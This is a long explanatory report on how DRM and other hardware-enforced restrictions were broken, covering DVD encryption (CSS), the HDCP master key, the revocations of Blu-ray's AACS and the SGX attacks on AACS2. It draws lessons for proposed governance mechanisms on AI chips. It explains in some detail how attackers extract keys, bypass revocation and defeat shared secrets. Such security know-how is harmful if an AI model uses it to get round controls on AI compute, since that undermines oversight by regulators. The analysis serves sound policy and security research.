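# How long hardware-enforced restrictions last: the record of DRM, game consoles, secure enclaves and mining limiters, and what it implies for AI chips

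## What a hardware-enforced restriction is, and what it means to break one

Several groups of researchers have proposed building rules about the use of artificial intelligence into the chips it runs on. A chip might slow down once it had performed the amount of work its licence allowed, or stop working if its owner moved it to a country under export controls. These schemes remain largely policy proposals, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes, so nobody can test how long they would hold against owners who wanted to remove them. But manufacturers have sold devices with comparable restrictions for decades, and hobbyists, pirates, academics and rival firms have attacked them throughout that time.

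The proposed features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They are components in an AI chip, or in the equipment around it, that verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. Both supporters and sceptics cite older devices as precedents. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made an early optimistic case. It cited the iPhone, which will not install unauthorised applications, and the trusted platform module (TPM), a security component in PCs that some video games use against cheating. A CNAS follow-up, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), praised Apple's Secure Enclave as highly reliable but treated the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device with a built-in back door for officials, as a warning. Rohlf (2024) was more sceptical. He argued that the proposals closely resemble digital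 rights management (DRM), the copy protection on films and music, and that the iPhone is a weak precedent because anyone evading an export control would invest far more than people do in unlocking phones. Either side can cite game consoles. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk on the design of Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without being modified in this way.

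### The holder as the opponent

A hardware-enforced restriction is a limit on what a device will do that the device itself enforces against the person holding it. Most computer security, such as a password or a disk lock, protects an owner against outsiders, and the owner helps by locking the door, installing updates and reporting a theft. Schneier (1999) wrote in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" has no meaning without answers to questions such as "Secure from whom?" (here, the customer) and "Secure for how long?"

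Anderson and Kuhn (1996) wrote in *Tamper Resistance* that the critical question was whether an opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. Their example was the module that banks used to check PINs, in effect a small computer in a safe. A service engineer could have defeated it over two visits, but the banks did not see this as a problem because they kept the module under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. A satellite television subscriber, by contrast, keeps the card at home and can get several. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (1999), an analysis of threats to smart cards, notes that a cardholder can take cards into a laboratory, run any experiment on them, and destroy some to learn how the others work.

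Rules built into AI chips belong in the same category. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that chip security has mostly protected users, whereas here the users themselves could be the attackers. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get round a mechanism, which can mean a company that wants to avoid a regulation as well as a hostile state.

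The same device can both protect its holder and restrict what the holder can do. A bank card protects its holder against a thief, who lacks the PIN and has limited time before the holder notices the loss. Whether it also restricts the holder depends on what the bank keeps on the chip. If the card stores money, the chip has to prevent the cardholder from creating more by altering the balance. If the balance is kept on the bank's own computers, the cardholder has much less reason to tamper with the chip. An issuer with records of each cardholder's transactions can also bill or prosecute the cardholder for any discrepancy, though this does not deter a thief.

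An employer owns a company laptop, but the employee holds it. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how the laptop's TPM supports disk encryption and a checked start-up. If someone steals the laptop, the encryption protects both employer and employee. If the employer also sets the laptop to run only approved software, this restricts the employee, who takes it home every evening. The definition of a hardware-enforced restriction therefore has to depend on who holds the device, regardless of who owns it. In practice, the employment contract probably does more than the chip to keep such rules in place, since few people would risk their job to install unapproved software.

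When a customer rents a cloud server, the customer pays for the computing but the cloud company holds the machine. Some processors therefore offer an enclave, or trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes Intel's version as protection for sensitive computation on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. The enclave thus restricts the cloud company, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that current enclaves of this type are not secure against physical attacks and assume an honest manufacturer. A rule that binds the customer is much easier to enforce, because the cloud company can cut off anyone who breaks its terms. Tamper resistance hardly matters in that case, since the customer never gets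 near the hardware.

Holders also differ in skill and resources. In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. The *Tamper Resistance* chapter calls this a bit dated, because clever outsiders can now rent the kind of equipment funded organisations use, and some university teams work at the highest of these levels. The equipment an attacker needs depends largely on how deep into the device they must go. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, notes that the features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. Many board attacks need only a soldering iron, while changing the chip itself takes probing stations or ion beams. Designers therefore try to put everything that matters inside the chip.

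A claim that hardware resists tampering is therefore a claim about what attackers can afford. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that put tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker, and use "tamper-resistant" for measures that some attackers can afford to defeat and others cannot. A "tamper-evident" measure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent it.

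### Keys, signatures and start-up checks

Nearly all of these restrictions rest on cryptographic keys, which are long numbers. In a symmetric scheme, the same secret key locks and unlocks, so both ends must hold it. This is simple enough for very cheap devices. But if a host machine recognises its accessories this way, the host contains everything an attacker needs to make clones, as *Compromising devices security via NVM controller vulnerability* (2020) points out.

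In public-key cryptography, the maker signs a message with a private key that never leaves its premises, and any device can check the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence for AI chips that works this way. The licence provider signs each licence, and the chip holds the provider's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. Each licence names one chip, so it is useless on another. Each licence also has a number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one used, which stops the holder from going back to old licences. Someone who read out every bit of the chip still could not forge a licence, because the private key was never in it. An attacker's remaining options are to replace the public key, corrupt the meter that counts usage, or bypass the part that slows the chip down.

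A device's checks start from its root of trust, the first code and keys it relies on, which the manufacturer usually fixes in the silicon. The first start-up code, called the boot ROM, is permanent, so no update can correct it. In secure boot, the boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. PCs lacked such a chain, and *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, recounts how hobbyists stripped the copy-protection routines out of commercial programs for fun and competed to put the results online. A console that runs only signed code will not start a program altered in this way, because the alteration invalidates the signature.

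Attestation lets a remote party check the device. The hardware signs a statement about what it is and what it runs, and the recipient uses that statement to decide whether to send something, such as a film or a customer's data. To sign, the device must contain its own private key. The opponent has the device, and if they copy the key, they can sign false statements. The remedy is revocation, in which services or other devices refuse a key known to be compromised. This works only if someone finds out which key has leaked and the opponent still needs something from the services or devices that refuse it.

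Side-channel attacks and fault injection get around designs whose mathematics is sound. A chip's power consumption, timing and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data inside it, and measuring these side channels can reveal a key. Fault injection, or glitching, disturbs the chip's voltage or clock for an instant. Anderson and Kuhn explained that because signals take different times to pass through different parts of a chip, a very short disturbance affects only some of the transistors, and the processor executes a wrong instruction. If the correct instruction would have acted on a failed signature check, the chip continues as though the check had succeeded. Harrison and colleagues recommend repeating critical checks with random delays between them, and changing keys often enough that nobody can collect many measurements of one. They admit that it is difficult to fully prevent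 the slower side-channel attacks, which need thousands of measurements.

An attacker can also break a device through its software. From 2000 to 2005, Anderson and his students attacked the IBM 4758, then the leading commercial security module, and never found a way into its hardware. But they found flaws in the commands its banking software accepted that let a programmer with access to the host computer extract PINs or keys.

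### Three grades of break

News that someone has "broken" a device can refer to quite different events. Three grades need separate names:

- A break is demonstrated when an expert has made the restriction fail on a real device.
- It is packaged when someone has turned the technique into a product, download or service that ordinary users can manage.
- It is widespread when people have applied it to a large share of the devices in use.

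The time to break is the interval from first sale to one of these events. A figure means little without its grade, because a restriction can fail in a laboratory within months and still hold on almost every device in use ten years later. Turning a demonstration into a package takes further work, and someone has to want to do it. An academic may stop at publication, while a firm shut out of the printer cartridge market has a reason to continue.

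How much harm each grade does depends on what the restriction protects. For a film or a PC program, a demonstration can be enough, because the expert can publish an unprotected copy and nobody else has to break anything. When the restriction limits the device's own performance, other people with the device gain nothing until they can remove the limit from their own machines. A limit on training frontier AI models looks more like this second case. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as a typical scale for such training, so unlocking one chip changes very little. Attestation is more vulnerable to a single break, because someone with one stolen key could sign false reports until the key was revoked.

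### One device or all of them

COSIC, a security research group at KU Leuven in Belgium, separates the cost of discovering an attack from the cost of exploiting it. If discovery costs D once and applying the attack costs c per device, unlocking n devices costs D + nc, or D/n + c each. For example, if D were $1 million and c were $500, unlocking ten devices would cost $100,500 each, and unlocking ten thousand would cost $600 each. When n is large, the discovery cost per device is negligible, and the attack pays if c is less than an unlocked device is worth to its holder.

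A break is universal when c is close to zero, so that once published it works everywhere. Rohlf contrasts two cases. If every chip contains the same memory-safety bug, a programming error that can let an attacker run their own code, one working attack applies to all of them. If the attacker must use custom equipment to extract a different key from each chip, the total cost grows with every chip. Console modchips, small add-on circuits that disable a console's checks, fall somewhere in between, because one design fits every unit of a model but someone has to install it in each console. COSIC nonetheless lists them, with pay-television cards, under "Break Once Run Everywhere".

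IOActive (2025), a security firm that found a way to read a common type of write-once chip memory, judged that its method added little risk for products with a separate secret in each device, but substantial risk for products that shared one secret. Separate secrets don't protect against a bug in code that every device runs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that even states could not plausibly afford to edit or probe thousands of AI chips one by one, and that the more serious danger is a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run. This seems right if each chip requires delicate laboratory work, but it would not hold if a technician could finish the attack on each device in an hour. An AI accelerator is also worth enough to justify far more labour than a console.

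### Whether the maker can repair it

Some breaks exploit software that the maker can replace. The maker can sign and distribute a corrected version, but the holder has to install it, and a holder who benefits from the flaw has no reason to. CNAS suggests that expiring licences could compel holders to update, because a chip would stop working until its holder accepted the new version. This would fail if the flaw already let the holder skip the licence check. Even cooperative users can be slow to update. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined two products that relied on Intel's SGX enclaves, the Secret Network blockchain and the PowerDVD film player. It found that neither met its original security goals, even though Intel had repeatedly issued patches, and attributed this to long update timelines and a complicated manual process.

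Other flaws are in the boot ROM or the circuits themselves, and the maker can fix those only in new hardware. Every unit already sold stays vulnerable for the rest of its working life, so the number of devices sold before a flaw is found matters as much as when it is found.

A few breaks cannot be repaired. If millions of discs and players depend on one secret and it leaks, the maker cannot change it without making the discs people already own unplayable. Releasing a later product will not remove the copies that have already spread.

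## Secrets shared by every device: DVD encryption and the HDCP video link

DVD encryption is the best-known case of a break that nobody could repair. In 1996 the film studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption scheme from Matsushita and Toshiba, and by the end of 1999 anyone could download a free program that removed it. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), Intel's encryption for the cable between a player and a screen, failed in a similar way in 2010. Both were shared-secret designs, in which anyone who extracts or calculates one secret can defeat the protection on every device. The alternative is to give each device its own key that reveals nothing useful about any other device's key.

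It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a product relies on a shared secret. CSS gave different keys to different makes of player, HDCP gave a different key to every device, and both could revoke a leaked key. But the keys were mathematically related, so anyone who had a few of them could work out the rest.

### How a player unlocks a DVD

CSS has three layers of keys. A title key scrambles the film, a disc key encrypts the title key, and player keys encrypt the disc key. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes each disc as carrying 409 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. The player decrypts the copy that matches its own key, checks the result against a value on the disc, and then decrypts the title key and uses it to unscramble the film.

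Manufacturers had to hide the player keys from their customers. In a court declaration about DVD encryption, Touretzky (2001) wrote that hardware players stored the key in a chip, while programmers hid it in the code of software players. If a key leaked, the studios could stop using it on future discs, and players that relied on it could not open new films. The leaked key would still open discs people already owned.

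The leak came from a software player. The Register (1999) reported that Xing Technologies, a subsidiary of RealNetworks, had left its player key unencrypted. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (S.D.N.Y. 2000), one of the lawsuits that followed, the federal trial court in Manhattan found that Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms online had reverse-engineered a licensed player in late September 1999. They wrote a small Windows program called DeCSS, and Johansen posted it on his website. The studios found out in October.

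DVDs went on sale in early 1997, so CSS lasted about two and a half years. The demonstrated and packaged breaks arrived almost together, since DeCSS needed no skill to use. The studios' expert downloaded it in seconds and decrypted a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The studios dropped Xing's key from new discs, as Touretzky recorded, but by then it made little difference because the cipher was so weak.

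### Why 40 bits gave much less than 40 bits of protection

A CSS key is 40 bits long, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Stevenson attributed the length to American export rules, which limited encryption to a strength that governments could break by trying every key. The cipher was even weaker than a 40-bit key allows.

The CSS cipher combines two shift registers, simple circuits that each turn a starting value into a long stream of bits. Sixteen bits of the key set the start of one register and 24 bits set the other, and the cipher adds the two streams. Someone who knows a few bytes of the output can guess the start of the shorter register, subtract its stream, and check whether the remainder could have come from the longer one. That takes at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, guesses, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the start of the longer register as well. Stevenson (1999)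 reported this attack in *More on CSS* on 30 October, about a month after DeCSS appeared.

His fuller analysis, dated 8 November, removed the need for a player key. Each disc carries a check value so that a player can confirm it has found the right disc key, and an attacker can use the same value to test guesses. Using the weakness in the cipher, Stevenson cut the search from 2⁴⁰ steps to 2²⁵, about 34 million. A home computer of the time, with a 450 MHz Pentium III, found a disc key in under 18 seconds. The same weakness let anyone with one working player key calculate others. The Register reported that DeCSS's developers claimed to have found more than 170 further keys, starting from Xing's.

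This made revocation pointless, because dropping one key, or all of them, would not stop a program that could work out the disc key from the disc alone. The studios would have had to replace the cipher, and the S.D.N.Y. court noted that this might make every existing player obsolete.

A better cipher would have limited the damage but not prevented it. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, thought the break should have surprised nobody and treated the poor algorithm as one flaw among several. Even with perfect cryptography, Xing's key would have opened the discs already pressed with a copy of the disc key encrypted under it. But the studios could then have protected later releases by leaving that copy out, which is roughly what Blu-ray's designers set out to do.

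### How two HDCP devices agree on a key

HDCP protects a film after a player has decrypted it, while the picture travels along a cable to a screen and could be copied perfectly. Intel published version 1.0 of its *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* in February 2000. Any licensed player has to work with any licensed screen, including one from a company that did not exist when the player was made. The two devices must agree on a secret key even though an eavesdropper can read every message between them.

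Standard public-key cryptography can do this, but HDCP's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic components of a chip, so that it would add very little to the price of a television. They told Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues about this limit, and *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* blames it for the designers' decision to invent their own algorithms. The resulting system closely resembled a scheme that Rolf Blom published in the 1980s. Blom had recognised from the start that enough users could break his scheme by pooling their keys.

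The licensing authority holds one master secret, in effect a table of 40 by 40 large numbers. Each device has a public list of twenty ones and twenty zeros, called its key selection vector. The authority uses this list and the master table to calculate the device's private key, a list of 40 numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public lists. Each device then adds up its own private numbers at the positions where the other device's list has a one. The authority calculates the private keys so that both devices get the same total, which becomes their shared key.

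A toy version with a two-by-two table shows how this works and why it fails. Suppose the secret table has rows (3, 5) and (5, 2), and all arithmetic is modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. To make a device's private key, the authority multiplies the first column by the first number in the device's public vector and the second column by the second number, then adds the results. Device A, with the public vector (1, 0), gets the first column, (3, 5). Device B, with the public vector (1, 1), gets the sum of the two columns, (8, 7).

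A now multiplies its private numbers by B's public ones and adds the results, which gives 3×1 + 5×1 = 8. B does the same with its own private numbers and A's public ones and gets 8×1 + 7×0 = 8. Both now have the same key, and an eavesdropper who has seen only the public numbers, (1, 0) and (1, 1), cannot tell what it is.

But suppose someone extracts both private keys. Subtracting A's from B's gives (8, 7) − (3, 5) = (5, 2), which is the second column of the table. A's key is the first column, so the attacker has the authority's whole secret. They can invent a device with the public vector (2, 3) and calculate its private key as 2×(3, 5) + 3×(5, 2) = (21, 16), or (10, 5) modulo 11. A will accept the forged device because both compute the same number. A gets 3×2 + 5×3 = 21, or 10 modulo 11, and the forged device gets 10×1 + 5×0 = 10.

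The flaw is that the calculation is linear. If one public vector is the sum of two others, its private key is the sum of their private keys. Each private key therefore gives a set of linear equations for the master table, and enough keys determine the whole table. Two keys are enough in the toy case, and about 40 are enough in HDCP.

### What Crosby and colleagues predicted

Crosby and colleagues published this analysis in 2001, when few people owned HDCP equipment. The 40 keys have to be independent, since a key that can be calculated from the others adds nothing. In their simulations, 40 randomly chosen keys were sufficient 29.5 per cent of the time, 44 keys 94 per cent, and 50 keys 99.9 per cent. Devices reveal their public vectors to anyone who asks, so an attacker could check that a set of devices would be sufficient before opening them. A desktop computer could then finish the attack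 in a few seconds.

They suggested that an attacker could get keys by taking apart 40 software players or 40 devices, or by applying for a licence, which supplied 10,000 keys for $16,000. They said the authority was selling a large portion of its master secret to every licensee.

HDCP's revocation list names the public vectors of compromised devices, so it would not stop someone with the master table, who can produce new ones. A forged screen could also repeat the player's own public vector back to it, because the standard did not require devices to reject a vector identical to their own, and no list could block that. If the authority signed every public vector, attackers could not forge new ones, but they could still eavesdrop on any connection or clone a real device.

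Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design built from standard parts would need fewer than 30,000 gates. HDCP's designers therefore saved perhaps 20,000 gates per device by accepting a system that would fail completely once someone collected a few dozen keys.

About five years after the warning, *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, observed that Hollywood was still relying on HDCP as it had planned to before the warning. By then, manufacturers had a growing stock of equipment that a new scheme would have to work with.

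### The master key appears

On 14 September 2010 news sites reported that someone had posted the HDCP master key online, and two days later Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. The key appeared ten and a half years after the first specification and nine years after the prediction. Many people assumed that an insider had leaked it.

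The people who say they were responsible gave their account fourteen years later in *The Master Key*, a talk at a hacker conference (segher and Wanda, 2024). They said they had calculated the key in the way Crosby and colleagues described. They started with seven to nine device keys that manufacturers had carelessly left in firmware updates, and got the rest from Nvidia graphics cards. A colleague bought about 45 of these cards from an online shop and later returned them. The shop refunded the current price, which had risen, so the group made a small profit.

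The cards had been easy to read because of a second shared secret. Each card stored its HDCP key in encrypted form, and the secrets needed to decrypt it were in a security processor on the graphics chip. Nvidia had put the same secrets in every one of these chips and had not tied the encrypted key to the individual card. A flaw in the processor let software work out secrets it was not supposed to be able to read. Once the group had them, it could recover the HDCP key from any card of the affected type.

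Nvidia had already corrected the flaw in its next generation before segher and Wanda looked at it, so only three older products were vulnerable, but they were enough for the attack to succeed. When a whole industry shares one master secret, an attacker can choose the worst-protected product from several hundred licensees, and careful work by the other licensees does not protect anyone. CSS had failed at Xing for the same reason.

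On AI chips, shared secrets threaten attestation more than they threaten licences that a chip checks with a public key. If a manufacturer used a common secret to calculate or encrypt all the chips' attestation keys, an attacker who opened a single chip might be able to impersonate the whole production run.

### Intel's response and the Bochum demonstration

Intel did not withdraw HDCP. Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms* quoted Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop as saying that anyone wanting to use the key would have to build it into a chip, at great effort and expense. This was the main difference from DVDs. In *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, Schneier relayed the view that CSS could be broken in software but HDCP required custom hardware, so the film industry had less to fear from a downloadable program than from black-market devices.

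Benno Lomb, a final-year student at the Ruhr University in Bochum, disproved the part about expense the following year. He and his supervisor, Tim Güneysu, used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after buying it. *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (Lomb and Güneysu, 2011) describes a low-cost board that carried out all of HDCP's cryptography along with the video processing. Placed between a Blu-ray player and a television, the board decrypted the film and sent it to an unprotected screen. The parts cost about 200 euros, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011).

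Intel's estimate proved wrong within fourteen months, but its forecast that piracy would not suddenly increase may have been right. The university said that its device was of little interest to pirates, who had simpler methods. The university expected the weakness to persist for years because newer equipment had to work with older equipment.

### HDCP 2

Intel's replacement, HDCP 2, came out in 2008, before the master key appeared. It replaced the homemade mathematics with standard algorithms. Each receiver has its own key pair for RSA, a form of public-key cryptography, and a certificate signed by the licensing authority. Extracting one receiver's key therefore reveals nothing about the others, and the authority can usefully revoke it. A locality check also requires the receiver to answer a challenge within seven milliseconds, to stop people from relaying films over the internet.

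Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), a blog post, found two mistakes in how HDCP 2.1 combined sound algorithms. The first involved receivers that had nowhere safe to store the session's master secret, so they encrypted it and gave it to the transmitter to store. The transmitter chose a value that should never have been used twice, but receivers did not check who was transmitting, so an impostor could repeat an old value and trick the receiver into undoing its own encryption. Another researcher confirmed this flaw on a Samsung television and a Samsung phone. The second mistake was in the locality check, which came in two versions. An attacker in the middle could make each side use a different version and so gain unlimited time to answer.

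The licensing authority fixed both flaws in version 2.2, but only new devices received the fix. This failure was much milder than HDCP 1's because neither flaw exposed a secret shared by all receivers. Intel's *How to Find Out If a System Supports High-Bandwidth Digital Content Protection* shows that version 2.2 was still in use in October 2025.

The old version of HDCP has remained a way round the new one. In November 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky began selling a box that accepted HDCP 2.2 video and converted it to a form older equipment could use. When Warner Bros. and the licensing authority sued, LegendSky said that it only converted the protection to an earlier version and did not strip it. The parties settled in 2016. The master key to the earlier version is public, so the distinction makes little practical difference. A converter like this needs only a valid receiver key to decrypt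 the video, as any receiver does, so it does not have to break the new cryptography.

### Why business carried on

DVD sales kept growing after DeCSS. By the S.D.N.Y. ruling in August 2000, more than five million American households had a player, and DVDs brought in about 35 per cent of Warner Brothers' home-video revenue. The court still accepted that the studios had suffered serious harm, and nobody can say how much more they would have earned with CSS intact. But copying was still a nuisance in 2000, and most people presumably found it easier to rent the disc. After decrypting a film, the studios' expert spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the compressed picture, and sending the result over a home connection could take hours more.

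The licences continued to restrain manufacturers after the encryption was broken. A company could obtain CSS keys only by agreeing not to build players with a digital output suitable for copying. DeCSS let individuals ignore that rule on their computers, but Sony or Panasonic could hardly put it in a player. HDCP's licences worked in much the same way. In September 2010 an Intel spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, said that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP and that there were legal remedies against anyone who sold a device based on the leaked key. CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* said HDCP no longer worked as security, but it also predicted that mainstream manufacturers would keep their licences, because the system had always been "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

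The law did discourage some people. A conference abstract published by CCC, a German hackers' association, called devices that strip HDCP legally risky and presented a way of using the master key that was meant to avoid that risk. The hardware for it was on open sale by the end of 2011, as bunnie studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* announced.

This kind of control works on companies that sell to the public because they need licences, anyone can buy and examine their products, and they have a great deal to lose in court. It may work far less well on the owner of a data centre full of AI chips, who could unlock the chips secretly without selling anything that a regulator could buy and take apart. If the owner were also in a country that did not enforce the licence, very little would restrain them once the technical restriction had failed.

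## Replacing compromised keys: Blu-ray discs and satellite television cards

Blu-ray's designers assumed that people would extract keys from players, and DirecTV, the American satellite broadcaster, made a similar assumption about the smart cards in its subscribers' receivers. Both used renewable security, which relies on revocation, software updates or replacement hardware to limit how long each break stays useful. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), the specification for Blu-ray's encryption, lists renewability among its aims, and a DirecTV press release in Widescreen Review described the company's system in the same terms.

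A design meant never to fail has to make the first break as hard as possible, because its maker has no plan for afterwards. If keys can be replaced, the first break matters less than how long the maker takes to shut out a compromised key and how long attackers then take to find another.

### How a new disc excludes an old player

Eight companies, including Intel, Sony and Disney, developed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) to protect films on Blu-ray and on HD DVD, a rival format that Toshiba abandoned in 2008. AACS uses AES, a public encryption standard, with 128-bit keys. Attackers could not expect to find a mathematical shortcut like the one Stevenson found in CSS, so they had to extract keys from players.

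Each player holds a set of secret device keys. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains several encrypted copies of a number called the media key. The player uses its device keys to calculate a processing key, which decrypts one of the copies. The player then uses the media key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film. To exclude a player from future discs, the licensing body, AACS LA, issues a new media key block in which that player cannot decrypt any of the copies.

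AACS excludes compromised players with a method that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001, which needs entries mainly for the players it excludes. A simpler method would be to encrypt a separate copy of the key for every player and leave out the compromised ones. CSS did something similar with its 409 copies of the disc key. But AACS has room for about two billion players, and at 16 bytes each their entries would fill 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

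Suppose there are eight players, numbered 1 to 8, along the bottom of a tree. They join into pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), the pairs join into two groups of four, and the two groups meet at the top. Every position and every junction has its own key. Anyone who has the key for a junction can calculate all the keys below it, but none of the keys above it.

AACS LA gives each player the keys for the parts of the tree that do not contain it. Player 3 gets the key for position 4, the key for pair 1–2 and the key for group 5–8. From these it can calculate the key for every position except its own. To exclude player 3, AACS LA encrypts the media key once, with the key for position 3, which only the other seven players can calculate.

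To exclude players 3 and 4 together, AACS LA uses the key for pair 3–4. Player 3 holds the key for position 4, and player 4 holds the key for position 3, but the pair's key cannot be derived from either of these, or even from both together. HDCP, by contrast, was vulnerable to users pooling their keys.

Excluding players 3 and 6 takes an extra step, because the only junction above both is the top of the tree, and using its key would exclude everyone. Each group of four therefore also has its own tree of keys, which players in the other group never receive. AACS LA encrypts the media key once with the first group's key for position 3, so that players 1, 2 and 4 can read it, and again with the second group's key for position 6, so that players 5, 7 and 8 can.

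The specification gives an average of 1.28 entries for each excluded player, so excluding a thousand scattered players would take about 20 kilobytes of encrypted keys. The number of keys each player must store is also modest. Slides from a December 2007 talk published by CCC give it as ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1, where N is the number of players in the tree. That makes seven keys in the example and just under 500 for two billion players.

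### The break of December 2006 and the first round of new keys

In late December 2006, about nine months after HD DVD players went on sale, an anonymous programmer called Muslix released BackupHDDVD, which could decrypt a disc only if the user already had its title key. *AACS Decryption Code Released*, a post on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, described the program as not a big deal by itself but the first step in a "meltdown". People soon extracted title keys from WinDVD, a PC player that left them in the computer's memory after playing a disc. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* posts of January 2007 mention websites that claimed to list keys for about fifty films, roughly a third of the HD DVDs on Amazon.

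A title key opens only one film, but in February 2007 a Doom9 forum member known as Arnezami published a processing key that apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. CITP Blog's *AACS* (2007) attributed this to the way AACS LA had prepared the discs, which all seemed to use the same 512 processing keys. Each player could calculate exactly one of these keys. A single leaked key therefore worked on every disc, and AACS LA could infer from it only that the compromised player was among about 0.2 per cent of all possible players. If different discs had used different sets of keys, Arnezami would have had to publish many more, and each would have narrowed the search for the compromised player.

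AACS had better ways of identifying a compromised player, but the Princeton researchers had not seen them used. A studio could put a few moments of a film on the disc in eight slightly different versions, each encrypted with its own key, so that a pirated copy would show which version its player had been able to decrypt. Each such moment would cut the list of suspects to about an eighth, and eleven would be enough to identify one player among two billion. If someone ran a website that decrypted keys on request, AACS LA could send it fake disc headers that only half the suspects could read. Each answer would halve the list. The researchers could not explain why AACS LA had designed these tools and then not used them.

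AACS LA could easily tell that the leaks came from software players. In the spring of 2007 it announced that it had expired the keys of certain PC players and told their users to download new ones. Every copy of WinDVD relied on the same keys, so revocation affected all its users. For this reason, a newspaper summary quoted at the time by EFF, a digital-rights group, called the process "a blunt instrument".

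Discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its AnyDVD program to open them. According to CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others. AACS LA could identify and revoke the new key too, but its licences gave player manufacturers ninety days' notice, so SlySoft's customers could count on AnyDVD opening new discs for at least another three months.

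Suppose AACS LA takes *r* days to get discs that exclude a leaked key into the shops, and attackers then take *a* days to produce another. The newest discs are then safe for only *a* days in every *a* + *r*, which is a quarter of the time if *r* is 90 and *a* is 30. SlySoft had its next key ready before the new discs reached the shops, so in that round *a* was less than zero. Faster revocation would have helped a little, but pressing and shipping discs takes weeks, and an attacker with several keys in reserve can release them one at a time.

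As with CSS, each newly compromised key decrypts every disc the studios released before revoking it, because revocation changes only later discs. Revocation at best delays copying, but even a delay helps a studio that earns much of a film's revenue soon after release.

AACS LA might sometimes have done better not to revoke a compromised key. The Princeton researchers imagined an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and uses them to publish a few title keys every week. If AACS LA revoked the device keys, the attacker would have no more reason to hide them and could publish them, exposing every earlier disc. Most of those discs would stay protected if AACS LA did nothing. A patient attacker would therefore release title keys just slowly enough that revocation wasn't worthwhile.

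The designers tried to stop keys taken from living-room players from working in programs on ordinary PCs. According to the slides that CCC published, they did this by putting extra data on discs that hardware players read but PC drives do not. But PC software was easy enough to attack anyway. By December 2007, according to the same slides, SlySoft was breaking new media key blocks faster than AACS LA could update them.

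AACS did limit what each break exposed. Nobody published a master secret for it in this period, the way someone later did for HDCP, and AnyDVD, unlike DeCSS, needed regular updates. The need for updates made copying less convenient and gave SlySoft, AnyDVD's maker, a reason to charge. But anyone willing to pay SlySoft could still copy most discs, so revocation had not restored much protection.

### Ultra HD discs and Intel's enclave

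AACS LA designed a second version, AACS2, for Ultra HD Blu-ray, which arrived in 2015. It kept the specification secret and required stronger protection on PCs. Batori explained in *Full AACSess*, a talk at a German hacker conference in December 2023, that playing these discs on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD program and a processor with SGX, Intel's enclave. Ordinary software had been able to read WinDVD's keys, but it could not read the keys that PowerDVD kept inside the enclave.

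SGX also made AACS2 renewable in principle, because CyberLink could refuse to send keys to any PC without Intel's latest patches. But the patches were awkward to install, and refusing unpatched PCs would have turned away paying customers, so CyberLink chose to keep accepting them.

A research team that included Batori exploited this. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how the team used a known flaw to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched Intel PC. The team could then pass off its own software as a genuine enclave, and the service that supplied PowerDVD's keys sent it the AACS2 keys. Batori presented this in the talk as the first public compromise of the whole system, some eight years after launch. That is much longer than the first version lasted, although a company with a product to sell might have broken the system earlier and kept quiet, as SlySoft had.

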